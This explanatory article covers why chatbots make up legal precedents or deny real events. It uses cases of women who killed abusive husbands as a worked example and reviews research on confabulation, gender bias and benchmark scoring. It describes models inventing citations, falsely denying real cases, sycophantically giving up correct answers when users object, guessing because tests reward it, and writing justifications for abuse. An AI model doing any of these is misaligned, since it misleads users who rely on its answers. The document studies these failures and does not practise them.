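# Made-up precedents and denied events: how chatbots get historical cases wrong and resist correction

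## What does a chatbot draw on when it is asked about a past case?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. People often ask them about the past, such as whether a court has ruled on some point or whether a certain kind of accident has happened before. A chatbot may describe a court decision that was never made, or state that something never happened when the records show that it did. If the user objects, the chatbot may repeat its error or abandon a correct answer. Knowing what a chatbot draws on when it answers helps explain these errors.

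### From the question to the answer

Take the question "Has a court ever decided that a tenant may keep bees on a balcony?" Behind the chatbot is a large language model, a statistical model of text with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, usually with some element of chance, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 such rounds. If *c* is the text before the answer and *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ are the answer's tokens, the probability of the whole answer is

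P(*t*₁ … *t*ₙ | *c*) = P(*t*₁ | *c*) × P(*t*₂ | *c*, *t*₁) × … × P(*t*ₙ | *c*, *t*₁ … *t*ₙ₋₁)

None of the terms in this product measures whether the text is true. Once an answer has opened with "Yes", the later terms favour text that tends to follow a "Yes", such as the name of a case, a court or a year. The same calculation produces both real and invented names, without looking any of them up. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide from the US government's standards institute, treats false output as a natural result of the design, because a model that approximates the statistics of its training text will produce both accurate and inaccurate statements.

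The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust the weights so that it predicts each next token better. A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it might follow the question about bees with four more questions about tenants. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was pretrained to acquire language capabilities and then underwent substantial post-training to make it an effective assistant.

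Post-training also affects what a model does when it is unsure of an answer. Abstention means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 90% confidence, about nine in ten of them are right. According to one account, models invent cases because their training rewards guessing over abstaining.

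### What the weights hold, and up to when

A model's parametric memory is what it can recall from training alone, without reading a document. Nobody can open the model's weights and list the court decisions inside. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, point out that an observer cannot verify from outside whether a model has a given fact. If the model answers wrongly, the fact may be in the weights but not brought out by that question, or it may never have been in the training text. Their working rule is to call a fact accessible if some rewording of the question, with no hint added, brings out the right answer.

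Parametric memory also ends at the training cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's page on its flagship model, gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives June 2026 for the model of that name. A judgment on balcony bees from mid-May 2026 could therefore be in Claude Fable 5.1's training data, but it would fall after Astra's cutoff.

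However, a model's knowledge has no sharp cutoff. Anthropic publishes a "reliable" cutoff, the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable. For the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, that date is February 2025. Its training data run to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* A court decision from the months in between may or may not have left a trace in the model's weights.

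### What the context adds

The model's other source is its context, which is all the text available to it when it answers. This includes the user's question, the earlier conversation, and some text that the user seldom sees. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's apps put a standing text, the system prompt, at the start of every conversation, partly to supply current information. Other material may follow it. In an exchange Simon Willison published on his blog, Claude listed memory notes, tools for consulting past chats, and guidelines for web search, though a model's description of its own context is weak evidence.

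A system prompt can give a chatbot information about events after its training data ends. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) reproduces, in English, a prompt dated 24 July 2026 for a model with a reliable cutoff at the end of May. On 12 June, Anthropic had suspended access to two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with US export controls; it restored access on 1 July. The model's weights would contain nothing about these events, but a notice in the prompt describes them, states that it is Claude's only source for them, and instructs the model not to deny that the suspension happened.

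Retrieval, the more general method, means fetching documents, for example by web search, and placing them in the context. For the question about bees, the program might query a search engine, fetch several pages and insert passages from them. The model then predicts its answer from a context that includes those passages. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that this leaves the weights unchanged. A fetched judgment therefore does not become part of parametric memory, and the program will need to fetch it again for another conversation.

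A chatbot's context usually has enough room for the judgments it needs. Claude Fable 5.1's context holds a million tokens, which Anthropic puts at roughly 555,000 words. Getting the right document into the context is harder. Web search may be off, the query may use the wrong words, or the decision may be in a database that the search engine can't reach. Even when the right document is retrieved, the document may contradict what the model recalls from training. This is called a knowledge conflict, and the final answer may follow either source.

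### Four outcomes and one further question

A user may ask about a particular decision that is real or one that is not, and in either case the model may affirm or deny that it exists.

| | The model affirms the case | The model denies the case |
|---|---|---|
| **The case is real** | Correct affirmation | False denial |
| **The case is not real** | Invented case | Correct denial |

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Inventing a case and denying that a real one happened both fit this definition, though the word more readily suggests the first. A fabricated citation is a reference, such as a name, volume and page, to a case, article or book that does not exist. The table has no cell for abstention, because answering "I don't know" neither affirms nor denies anything.

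The table works for one identified case at a time, which matters when the question is general, such as whether any court has let a tenant keep bees. Some court may well have done so, and a chatbot that answers "yes" is then right even if it made up the decision it cites. The table also does not catch answers that name a real decision but get the ruling wrong.

When a user disputes a model's answer, changing it is an improvement if the model had invented a case or denied a real one, and a new error if the answer was correct. Giving way to a mistaken user is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user against the evidence. A model that always gave way would correct every error that users pointed out, but it would also abandon every correct answer they disputed. A test of how well a model takes correction therefore has to include mistaken objections as well as sound ones. The content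 of the objection also matters, because a copy of the judgment gives the model the text of the decision to draw on, while "That's wrong" adds only the user's word to the context.

### What it takes to say "never"

The answers "there is a case" and "there has never been a case" need very different support. Suppose the question is whether any court has ever let a tenant keep bees on a balcony. One real decision that did so proves that there is a case, and is a counterexample to the claim that there has never been one. To prove that there has never been one, someone must go through every decision of every court, or have some other ground for ruling the case out, such as that the court in question did not yet exist.

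A model cannot do a complete search of past decisions from parametric memory. Many decisions never appear in any text that developers could collect, and others came after the training cutoff. Even for decisions that were in the training data, the model has no procedure for checking each one and confirming that none fits. When it writes "No court has ever decided this", it is producing a likely continuation of the text without having searched.

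If a model can't name a case, that is some evidence that the case doesn't exist, and the evidence is stronger if the case would be well known. Suppose a reader thinks a decision is as likely to exist as not, and suppose the model would name a real decision with probability *r* and never invents one. If the model names nothing, the probability that the decision exists falls from one half to (1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*). As an illustration, if *r* is 0.95 for a famous ruling, the probability falls to about 5%. If *r* is 0.2 for an obscure ruling of a local court, it falls only to about 44%. A chatbot's denial is therefore weaker evidence when the case would be obscure, and those are the cases a user could not easily find without help.

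The wording of a negative answer should match the evidence behind it. "I know of none" describes the model's parametric memory. "I found none" reports the result of a search, and its reliability depends on which databases, search terms and years the search covered. "There is none" is a claim about the world. A model without access to search can usually justify only "I know of none". If it writes "there is none" instead, it presents a gap in its memory as a fact about history, and if the case is real, the answer is a false denial.

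Anthropic asks for similar restraint in the prompt for Claude Opus 5. The prompt tells the model to say that it often can't know about events that may have happened after its cutoff, and to neither confirm nor deny claims about them without search. That instruction covers recent events, but the same problem arises with a little-known judgment from 1987, where the cutoff date gives no sign that the model may not know.

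Some negative claims can be checked because they cover a set of records small enough to search completely. For example, a program with all the judgments a court published in 2025 can check whether any of them mentions bees. A judge may also have written that a question is new to the court. A chatbot with that judgment in its context can report who said so and when, which is a narrower and better-supported claim than saying the question has never come up.

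Researchers who study what a model can recall face the same asymmetry. One right answer shows that the model can access a fact, but a run of wrong answers doesn't show that it can't, because the next rewording might have worked. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the number of questions the model never gets right as an upper bound on the number of facts it cannot access, since further rewordings can lower that number but never raise it.

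### Two senses of "precedent"

In law, a precedent is an earlier decision that later courts follow or consider. Some precedents are binding, meaning that a lower court must follow the ruling of the court above it, while others, such as a ruling from another country, are only persuasive. In ordinary speech, a precedent is any earlier instance of something, whether or not a court was involved.

The two senses of "precedent" can give opposite answers to one question. A jury gives no reasons for an acquittal, and the verdict binds no later court, so a lawyer would not call the verdict a precedent, but a historian or journalist may. Someone who asks about women who killed abusive husbands may want a ruling to cite, or may want to know whether any such woman has ever gone free. "There is no precedent" could be a true answer to the first question and a false denial in answer to the second. Anyone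 checking such an answer for errors first needs to settle which sense the question used.

### Hallucination or confabulation

Researchers disagree about what to call these errors. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, and a confabulation is a false memory that a person reports without meaning to deceive. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) draws on a clinical type called provoked confabulation, in which a person who doesn't know the answer to a question gives one anyway. A chatbot asked about an obscure case can do much the same.

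NIST uses "confabulation" as its official term for confidently stated but false content that may mislead users, and treats "hallucination" as colloquial. In a footnote, it reports that some commenters objected to "hallucination" and "fabrication" because they attribute human characteristics to software. *Confabulation* (2024) collects further reasons for the switch. The word does not imply that a model has sensory experiences, is more considerate of people with mental illness, and signals that no malice is involved. HITRUST, a body that writes security requirements, has a different reason, which is that it regards hallucination as often a useful feature of systems that work by chance, and confabulation as almost always unwanted.

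The case for replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation" is weaker than it looks. "Confabulation" is also a psychiatric metaphor, as *Confabulation* concedes, so it is open to the same criticism that it treats software as a patient, and many researchers use the two words interchangeably. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues accepted that the metaphor needs care but argued that "hallucination" had spread because it points to something important.

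They used "confabulation" only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that fixes the program's chance picks). In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. The term excludes errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data were wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the term in the same way, describing confabulation as answering without enough knowledge, with results that are arbitrary or contradict one another.

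Kim and colleagues define confabulation differently from the *Nature* paper, although Yarin Gal co-wrote both. For them, it is a confident error that persists through every rewording and every change of settings. If some rewording yields the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", a name that refers to people who readily say how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know it was Noah. If the model is never right but sometimes admits doubt, they do not count the error as a hallucination.

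The two schemes can classify a chatbot's invented decision about bees differently. If the chatbot names a different non-existent case each time, both schemes count this as confabulation. If it sometimes names the real case, only the *Nature* paper's scheme does, and if it always gives the same wrong name, only Kim and colleagues' scheme does.

The meaning of "hallucination" is hardly more settled. Kim and colleagues reviewed papers on text with that word in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025, and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they asked, 23 said hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so. Two published hallucination rates may therefore differ only because one team counted errors that began "I'm not sure, but perhaps" together with confident inventions.

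## How should a chatbot answer a question about women who killed abusive husbands?

If a user asks a chatbot whether women have killed husbands who abused them and what the courts decided, the answer to the first question is yes, as court records from several countries prove. The second question has no single answer, because juries have acquitted some of these women and convicted others of manslaughter or murder, and appeal courts have overturned several of the results. A chatbot would be wrong to say that such killings never happened, and it can also misstate what the courts decided even if every case it names is real.

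### What the courts decided

| Woman | Place and year of the killing | Relationship to the dead man | First verdict | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Francine Hughes | Michigan, 1977 | Wife or ex-wife (accounts differ) | Not guilty by reason of temporary insanity | The same |
| Judy Norman | North Carolina, 1985 | Wife | Voluntary manslaughter | The same, after two appeals |
| Angélique Lyn Lavallee | Manitoba, 1986 | Unmarried partner | Acquittal | The same, after two appeals |
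| Kiranjit Ahluwalia | England, 1989 | Wife | Murder | Manslaughter, 1992 |
| Sally Challen | England, 2010 | Wife | Murder | Manslaughter, 2019 |

The two acquittals rest on different grounds. Francine Hughes set fire to her house while James "Mickey" Hughes, who had long abused her, was asleep inside. The jury acquitted her on grounds of temporary insanity and never ruled that she had acted in self-defence. Her lawyer, Arjen Greydanus, told reporters decades later that temporary insanity was "a hook". According to the Portland Press Herald, he did not think a traditional self-defence argument would have led to an acquittal.

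Lavallee's jury did accept self-defence. Morris and Pilon recount in *The Battered Wife Defence* (1990), a research paper for Canada's Parliament, that Kevin Rust beat Lavallee during a party at their house and threatened to kill her. She shot him in the back of the head as he walked out of the room. A psychiatrist testified that years of violence had left her feeling trapped and convinced that Rust would kill her. The trial court acquitted her in September 1987, Manitoba's Court of Appeal ordered a new trial in June 1988, and the Supreme Court of Canada restored the acquittal on 3 May 1990, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Angélique Lyn Lavallee v. Her Majesty the Queen*.

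The legal difficulty was that Rust was leaving the room, and Canadian judges had read into the law of self-defence a requirement that the danger be imminent. Justice Bertha Wilson compared a battered woman to a hostage whose captor says he will kill her in three days. If the hostage reasonably believes that only killing him will save her, she need not wait for the third day. Expert evidence could help a jury understand why a battered woman saw no other way out. Wilson added that being a battered woman does not in itself entitle anyone to an acquittal.

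A year earlier, the Supreme Court of North Carolina had applied the imminence requirement strictly in *State v. Norman* (1989). The defendant had endured about twenty years of beatings, threats and forced prostitution. On the night of the killing she took her grandchild to her mother's house, came back with a pistol and shot her husband three times as he slept. The trial judge refused to let the jury consider self-defence. The jury convicted her of voluntary manslaughter, and she was sentenced to six years in prison. The state's Court of Appeals granted a new trial, but the Supreme Court reversed. It found no evidence that she reasonably believed death or great bodily harm to be imminent, since her husband had been asleep for some time. The majority, with one justice dissenting, feared that a looser rule would make killings lawful based on a person's own predictions of future assaults.

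The Supreme Court of North Carolina declined to overrule its decision in *Norman* in a much less famous case, *State v. Grant* (1996). Pamela Warlick Grant had killed her husband, and a psychologist testified that she suffered from battered woman syndrome, a pattern of psychological effects that experts attribute to prolonged abuse. According to the opinion, she was convicted of first-degree murder and sentenced to life in prison.

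In England, appeal judges quashed murder convictions in both cases in the table, but neither woman was acquitted. Ahluwalia threw petrol into her husband's bedroom and set it alight, and he died six days later. Her lawyers attacked the legal test for provocation, a partial defence that reduced murder to manslaughter, because it required a "sudden and temporary loss of self-control". The Court of Appeal kept the test and, according to a law report in The Independent, considered any change a matter for Parliament. Her appeal succeeded because of fresh psychiatric evidence. According to Casemine's summary of the judgment, *Regina v. Kiranjit Ahluwalia*, a medical report from before the trial had indicated depression, but her defence had not used it. The report might have supported diminished responsibility, another partial defence, based on an abnormality of mind. The judges ordered a retrial,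 and a case note from an association of London criminal solicitors, LCCSA's *R v Ahluwalia (1992)* (1992), records that she was sentenced for manslaughter that September.

Challen's appeal followed a similar course. She had killed her husband of 31 years with a hammer, and her lawyers argued that he had subjected her to coercive control, a pattern of domination that deprives a partner of the means to resist or leave. Crimeline's *Sally Challen [2019] EWCA Crim 916* reports the court's view that coercive control is not a defence to murder and matters only as part of provocation or diminished responsibility. The judges quashed her conviction because a psychiatrist had since diagnosed two disorders that the trial jury never heard about. They ordered a retrial, but prosecutors accepted a guilty plea to manslaughter instead. The Solicitors Journal gives her sentence as nine years and four months,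 and Garden Court Chambers (2019) reported that she was released on 7 June 2019.

Scholars have collected many more cases than these. *Defending Battered Women on Trial* (University of British Columbia Press) examines the trials of eleven Canadian women in the fifteen years after *Lavallee*. Ten of the women had killed their partners. *L'homicide conjugal féminin, de Marie-Josephte Corriveau (1763) à Angélique Lyn Lavallée (1990)* (Frigon, 1996) traces such killings in Canada back to the eighteenth century.

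Court decisions can prove that a kind of killing has happened, but not how common it is. Working that out requires a count of all homicides between partners, broken down by the victim's sex. Even that count would not show how often women kill abusive husbands, because it would not separate men who had abused their wives from men who had not.

### What a good answer contains

A chatbot with reliable access to these facts could answer along these lines:

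> Yes. Judy Norman shot her sleeping husband in North Carolina in 1985, and Kiranjit Ahluwalia and Sally Challen killed their husbands in England in 1989 and 2010. All three were convicted of manslaughter, Ahluwalia and Challen after an appeal court quashed their murder convictions. Juries acquitted Francine Hughes in Michigan on grounds of temporary insanity and Angélique Lavallee in Canada on grounds of self-defence. Some accounts call the man Hughes killed her ex-husband, and Lavallee was not married to her partner. The law differs between places, and these well-known cases do not show how such trials usually end.

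The first three women named fit the user's question, and the other two nearly do. The Los Angeles Times (2017) called James Hughes the husband of Francine Hughes. *'Burning Bed' murder case*, from the Michigan public broadcaster WKAR, and Langer's *Francine Hughes Wilson, whose 'burning bed' became a TV film, dies* call him her ex-husband. The difference may not matter to a reader interested in how courts treat abused women, but *Norman* is a safer counterexample to the claim that no wife has ever killed an abusive husband.

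The word "abused" also needs care. The judges in Challen's appeal expressed no view on whether she was a victim of coercive control, so an answer that said they had found coercive control would overstate the judgment. They did find enough evidence to support the claim that the relationship was abusive, and the prosecution's psychiatrist accepted at the appeal that she had been abused.

A short answer such as "Yes, Judy Norman did in North Carolina in 1985, and the results in court have varied" can correctly answer both halves of the question. Each additional name, date or prison sentence could be wrong. If a chatbot gives twelve details and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all twelve are right is 0.95¹², or about 54%. A chatbot answering from its training data without looking anything up may do better to give only the one or two cases it can describe reliably.

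### Wrong answers built from real cases

The wrong answers described from here on illustrate what could go wrong with this question. They are not records of conversations.

One likely error is confusing the killing with its legal outcome. A chatbot might say that no court has accepted self-defence from a woman who killed an abusive partner, which *Lavallee* refutes. It might say that Challen "won her case", which could leave a user thinking she was acquitted. It might also cite Hughes as proof that American law recognises self-defence against a sleeping man, although her verdict rested on insanity. That last mistake would matter little to a user who only wants historical examples, but a lawyer could build an argument on it.

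Reference pages contain errors of this kind too. The entry *Challen, Regina v* in an online case database wrongly says that the Court of Appeal substituted a verdict of manslaughter. The judges considered doing so but ordered a retrial instead, and Challen was convicted of manslaughter later, after she pleaded guilty. The headnote of ICLR's *In re Challen, decd* (2020), a law report on her later claim under her husband's will, gives this same sequence. A chatbot that retrieved only the database entry could summarise it faithfully and still be wrong about the case.

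An answer can also be accurate for one place but misleading as a general statement. "A woman who kills her husband when he isn't attacking her can't claim self-defence" roughly describes the outcome of *Norman*, but it is wrong about Canadian law after *Lavallee*, in which the Supreme Court allowed a jury to consider self-defence although no attack was in progress. An account of English law that stopped at Ahluwalia's appeal would also be incomplete. The judges in that appeal found no evidence at trial that would have let the jury treat battered woman syndrome as one of Ahluwalia's characteristics when it considered provocation. The Independent later reported that the syndrome had become part of the provocation argument in another English case, Sara Thornton's, once new medical evidence was available.

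When the user names a case, the chatbot may dismiss it. If the user brings up Lavallee, "Rust was her partner, but they weren't married" is a fair qualification. "There was no such case" is a false denial, and "that doesn't count, because she went to prison for it" is also false, because she was acquitted. A chatbot could also wrongly tell the user that the events of Hughes's case are fictional if it associates them mainly with *The Burning Bed*, the television film that dramatised them.

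A chatbot may also add an invented case to a list of real ones. The real cases may make the invented one harder to notice, because a user who looks up *Norman* and finds it may trust the rest of the list. A reader has to check that each case exists and that its outcome is correct, since a chatbot could name two real cases but attribute Lavallee's acquittal to Norman.

### From "rare" to "never"

The most basic failure would be to deny that any woman has killed an abusive husband. A chatbot might make this mistake by confusing the claim that women seldom kill their husbands with the claim that they never do. Even if such killings are rare, there could be thousands of them, and one is enough to disprove the denial.

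If each killing between partners independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a wife killing a husband who abused her, the chance that 10,000 killings include no such case is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. These figures are illustrative, but in a large enough population over a long enough history, a rare event is almost certain to have happened, so a reader who is told that such cases are rare should expect examples to exist.

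A chatbot that calls such killings rare should also say what it is comparing them with. Few marriages end with a wife killing her husband, but these cases may make up a much larger share of killings by women. Without the comparison, the user cannot check the claim, and a later paraphrase can easily turn "this is extremely rare" into "this doesn't happen".

A model might make this mistake because in most writing about partner violence the man is the attacker and the woman the victim, and it may follow that pattern even when a case is an exception. But unusual events also attract attention, which could make the mistake less likely. Hughes's trial inspired a book as well as the film, and Langer describes it as a textbook case of battered woman syndrome, so training text may contain far more about Hughes than about a typical man who killed his wife. If so, the risk of a false denial is greatest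 for cases such as Grant's, which go against the usual pattern and have had little publicity.

In one published example from a different subject, a chatbot called something rare when it could not find a case. *'It Was a Fatal Right-Wing Terrorist Incident'*, from the conservative news site Washington Free Beacon, reported on chatbots' answers about political violence in the United States. ChatGPT called assassinations with left-wing motives "exceptionally rare" and said it was "unable to identify any clear, well-documented cases" from recent years that were widely accepted as having such a motive, but it did not say they never happen.

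It is also unclear whether ChatGPT's answer was wrong. The Free Beacon's main objection concerned the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, because Utah officials had described the man charged as left-leaning. ChatGPT had mentioned the killing but said investigators had not publicly confirmed a clear left-wing motive. The dispute is about how to classify a known event, so it is weak evidence that chatbots turn "rare" into "never".

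### What experiments on gender and violence have measured

Several studies from 2026 tested whether models treat violence differently depending on the sex of the people involved. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (Prama, Fudolig and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to this question. It used 475 posts from a Reddit forum for relationship advice, each with one person in the role of victim and one in the role of perpetrator. A program rewrote every post in four versions, covering each combination of a male or female victim with a male or female partner. Four models then read all 1,900 texts and answered a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether the post described partner violence and whether the perpetrator intended to exert power and control.

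The table gives the share of posts for which each model answered "yes", in the two versions with a mixed-sex couple.

| Model | Violence: female victim, male partner | Violence: male victim, female partner | Intent: female victim, male partner | Intent: male victim, female partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 19.7% | 16.4% | 20.6% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.3% | 31.5% | 31.2% | 30.7% |
| GPT model | 16.2% | 12.2% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
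| Llama 4 | 31.1% | 30.6% | 31.9% | 21.7% |

All four models recognised violence less often when the victim was a man and his partner a woman, by between 0.5 and 4 percentage points. Llama 4's gap on intent was much larger, at about ten points. The paper's most striking figure for violence, a 9.5-point drop for Llama 4, comes from a different comparison, between a woman abused by a woman and a man abused by a woman.

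Prama and colleagues also used a regression to estimate how each person's sex affects whether a model recognises violence, allowing for differences between posts. They report that a female perpetrator consistently lowers the odds of recognition (the probability of a "yes" divided by the probability of any other answer). For the GPT model, the odds fall by about half, but because of how the regression is built, that figure applies to posts with a male victim. When the victim is a woman, the published ratios imply almost no change for the GPT model and a rise of about 50% for Llama 4. The effect therefore depends on the sex of both people, so the results don't show that models overlook violent women in general.

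There are also reasons to be cautious about the data. Gemini 3's results for female couples and male couples are identical on all ten questions, which is surprising because chance affects the answers, and may be a copying error. The paper gives the GPT model two names. The study shows that the models' answers changed with the sex of the people involved, but it can't show which answers were right because nobody had labelled the posts independently.

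Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, found larger gaps with a more artificial question. They asked ten models to rate their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), that it is acceptable to abuse a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Each model answered each version 50 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.48 for a woman and 7.00 for a man, and GPT-5.5 averaged 1.04 and 6.10. But Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot answered 1 every time, and DeepSeek V4-Flash answered 7 every time, whatever the victim's sex. Mistral Small 4 showed no statistically significant difference on abuse, though it rated torturing a man as more acceptable than torturing a woman. Users may therefore learn little about one chatbot from a finding about another.

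The relationship named in a prompt can also affect how a chatbot responds. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) asked six systems to write justifications for digital abuse. The two that usually refused did so less often when the victim was a partner than when she was a stranger.

Prama and colleagues gave the model the whole story, and Bolzoni and Capraro asked for a moral judgment about an imaginary case, so neither experiment tested whether models can recall a real one. A model could treat men and women identically in both tests and still deny that Judy Norman existed. The roles are also simpler than in the court cases. Each person in the Reddit posts has only one role, whereas Norman was both a victim of abuse and the person who killed.

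A direct test would compare two lists of decided cases, one of wives who killed abusive husbands and one of husbands who killed their wives. Researchers would match the cases by year and by how often each appears in online text, and add invented names to detect models that confirm any case they are asked about. They would ask about each case by name, with web search switched off. If models falsely denied more of the wives' cases than the husbands', that would be evidence that they extend the usual pattern to real exceptions. Similar rates of false denial would suggest that how much has been written about a case matters more than who killed whom.

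## Why does a model make up a precedent?

How much has been written about a case may also affect whether a model invents one in its place. Researchers have offered three compatible explanations for such inventions. Many facts appear too rarely in training text for a model to learn them. The tests that developers use to compare models reward a guess over "I don't know". Models also have an internal signal that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and it can lead them to make up an answer when a name is familiar but they lack the facts.

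### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) sets out the statistical explanation. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

They compare writing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is true. A model that writes only true statements has in effect sorted the true candidates from the false ones. If that sorting is hard, the model will write some false statements.

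To make this exact, let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors at all. Now build a test. Half its items come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random from *E*. The language model can serve as the judge, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Let err(judge) be the share of test items that this judge gets wrong, and err the probability that the model writes an error. Then

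err ≥ 2 × err(judge) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and those statements' share of the training distribution.

The bound follows from the two mistakes the judge can make:

- It can accept an error. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so if the judge accepts 10% of all errors, the model writes one of them more than 10% of the time.
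- It can reject a valid statement. If the rejected statements make up 10% of the training distribution, a calibrated model also puts about 10% of its probability below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that, so errors make up the rest.

If a judge makes both mistakes at a rate of 10%, it gets 10% of the test wrong, and the model writes errors about 20% of the time, minus the two corrections. Both corrections are usually small. One is small because errors far outnumber valid answers. For example, a birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The other, δ, is small because pretraining pushes it towards zero, since a model with a large δ could predict text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

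How hard the judging is depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns, and models seldom misspell. Birthdays follow none, so a model whose training text lacked a date cannot work it out. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound from the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by *N*, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

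err ≥ singleton rate − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows. The third term is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 points for a hundred million, so the bound is informative only for large bodies of text.

The singleton rate matters because, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of observations that occur only once indicates how likely the next observation is to be something new. Suppose ten passages of training text each report a court decision. Six report the same famous ruling, and each of the other four reports a different decision. The singleton rate is 4/10, so the chance that the next passage concerns a decision not yet covered is about 40%. (Ten passages are far too few for the theorem, but the counting works the same way.) A model may well have memorised the four decisions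 it saw once, but their number gives a rough indication of how many decisions it never saw.

Court decisions fit this description well. A few rulings appear in many textbooks, while a routine trial court decision may appear in only one database. Kalai and colleagues give no singleton rate for case law, so their theorem doesn't predict how often a model will invent a case. The theorem also assumes that users ask about each fact about as often as the training text mentions it. A lawyer looking for a precedent on a narrow point may ask about obscure decisions much more often than that, which could raise the error rate.

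The theory grew out of a complaint about invented references. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, gave non-existent article titles as their opening example. Their analysis did not cover user questions or the answer "I don't know", and the 2025 paper added both. The 2023 bound also depends on assumptions about how facts are distributed. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without one of these assumptions, the bound guarantees nothing once the training text exceeds a certain size.

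The 2025 paper describes other sources of error besides rarity. Training text contains mistakes, which models reproduce. Some models are also badly suited to a task. In ten trials, for example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. A related model that spelled the word out letter by letter got it right.

### Points for guessing

The statistical argument concerns models that have only been pretrained. Post-training could teach them to abstain, so the rarity of facts does not explain why a finished chatbot names a false case instead of saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention.

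Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for abstaining. If a model's best guess at the name of a case has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average. Even a guess with a 1% chance earns 0.01 on average, so abstaining never earns more on average than guessing.

The result changes if wrong answers cost points. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a confidence threshold that the test states in its instructions. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and the same guess now averages 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. Abstaining still scores 0 and is the better choice. In general, a guess pays only if its chance of being right is above *t*. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

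| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of a guess that is 30% likely to be right | Average score of a guess that is 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The scoring rule can also reverse the ranking of two models. Imagine a test of 100 questions on which both models answer 70 correctly and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the other 30. The model that abstains on those 30 scores 70. The model that guesses scores 79 on average, with 21 false answers. If each false answer loses 3 points, the guesser's average falls to 16 and the abstainer's score stays at 70.

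Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers on a ten-point scale, but the rubric may still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. A peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

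Kalai and colleagues did not test the scoring argument by training models under different rules. Another objection is that developers can reward abstention in training regardless of how public tests are scored. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model trained this way would look worse on most leaderboards, so the pressure to guess remains. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how companies behave, and the paper offers no direct evidence for it.

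There is better evidence that rewards can change how often a model guesses. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" during training and found that this directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. This result makes the proposed mechanism more credible, but it does not show that public tests made commercial chatbots guess.

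Kalai and colleagues also reject the objection that web search will solve the problem by letting a chatbot look up a case instead of guessing. They argue that searches sometimes fail, and when they do, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess.

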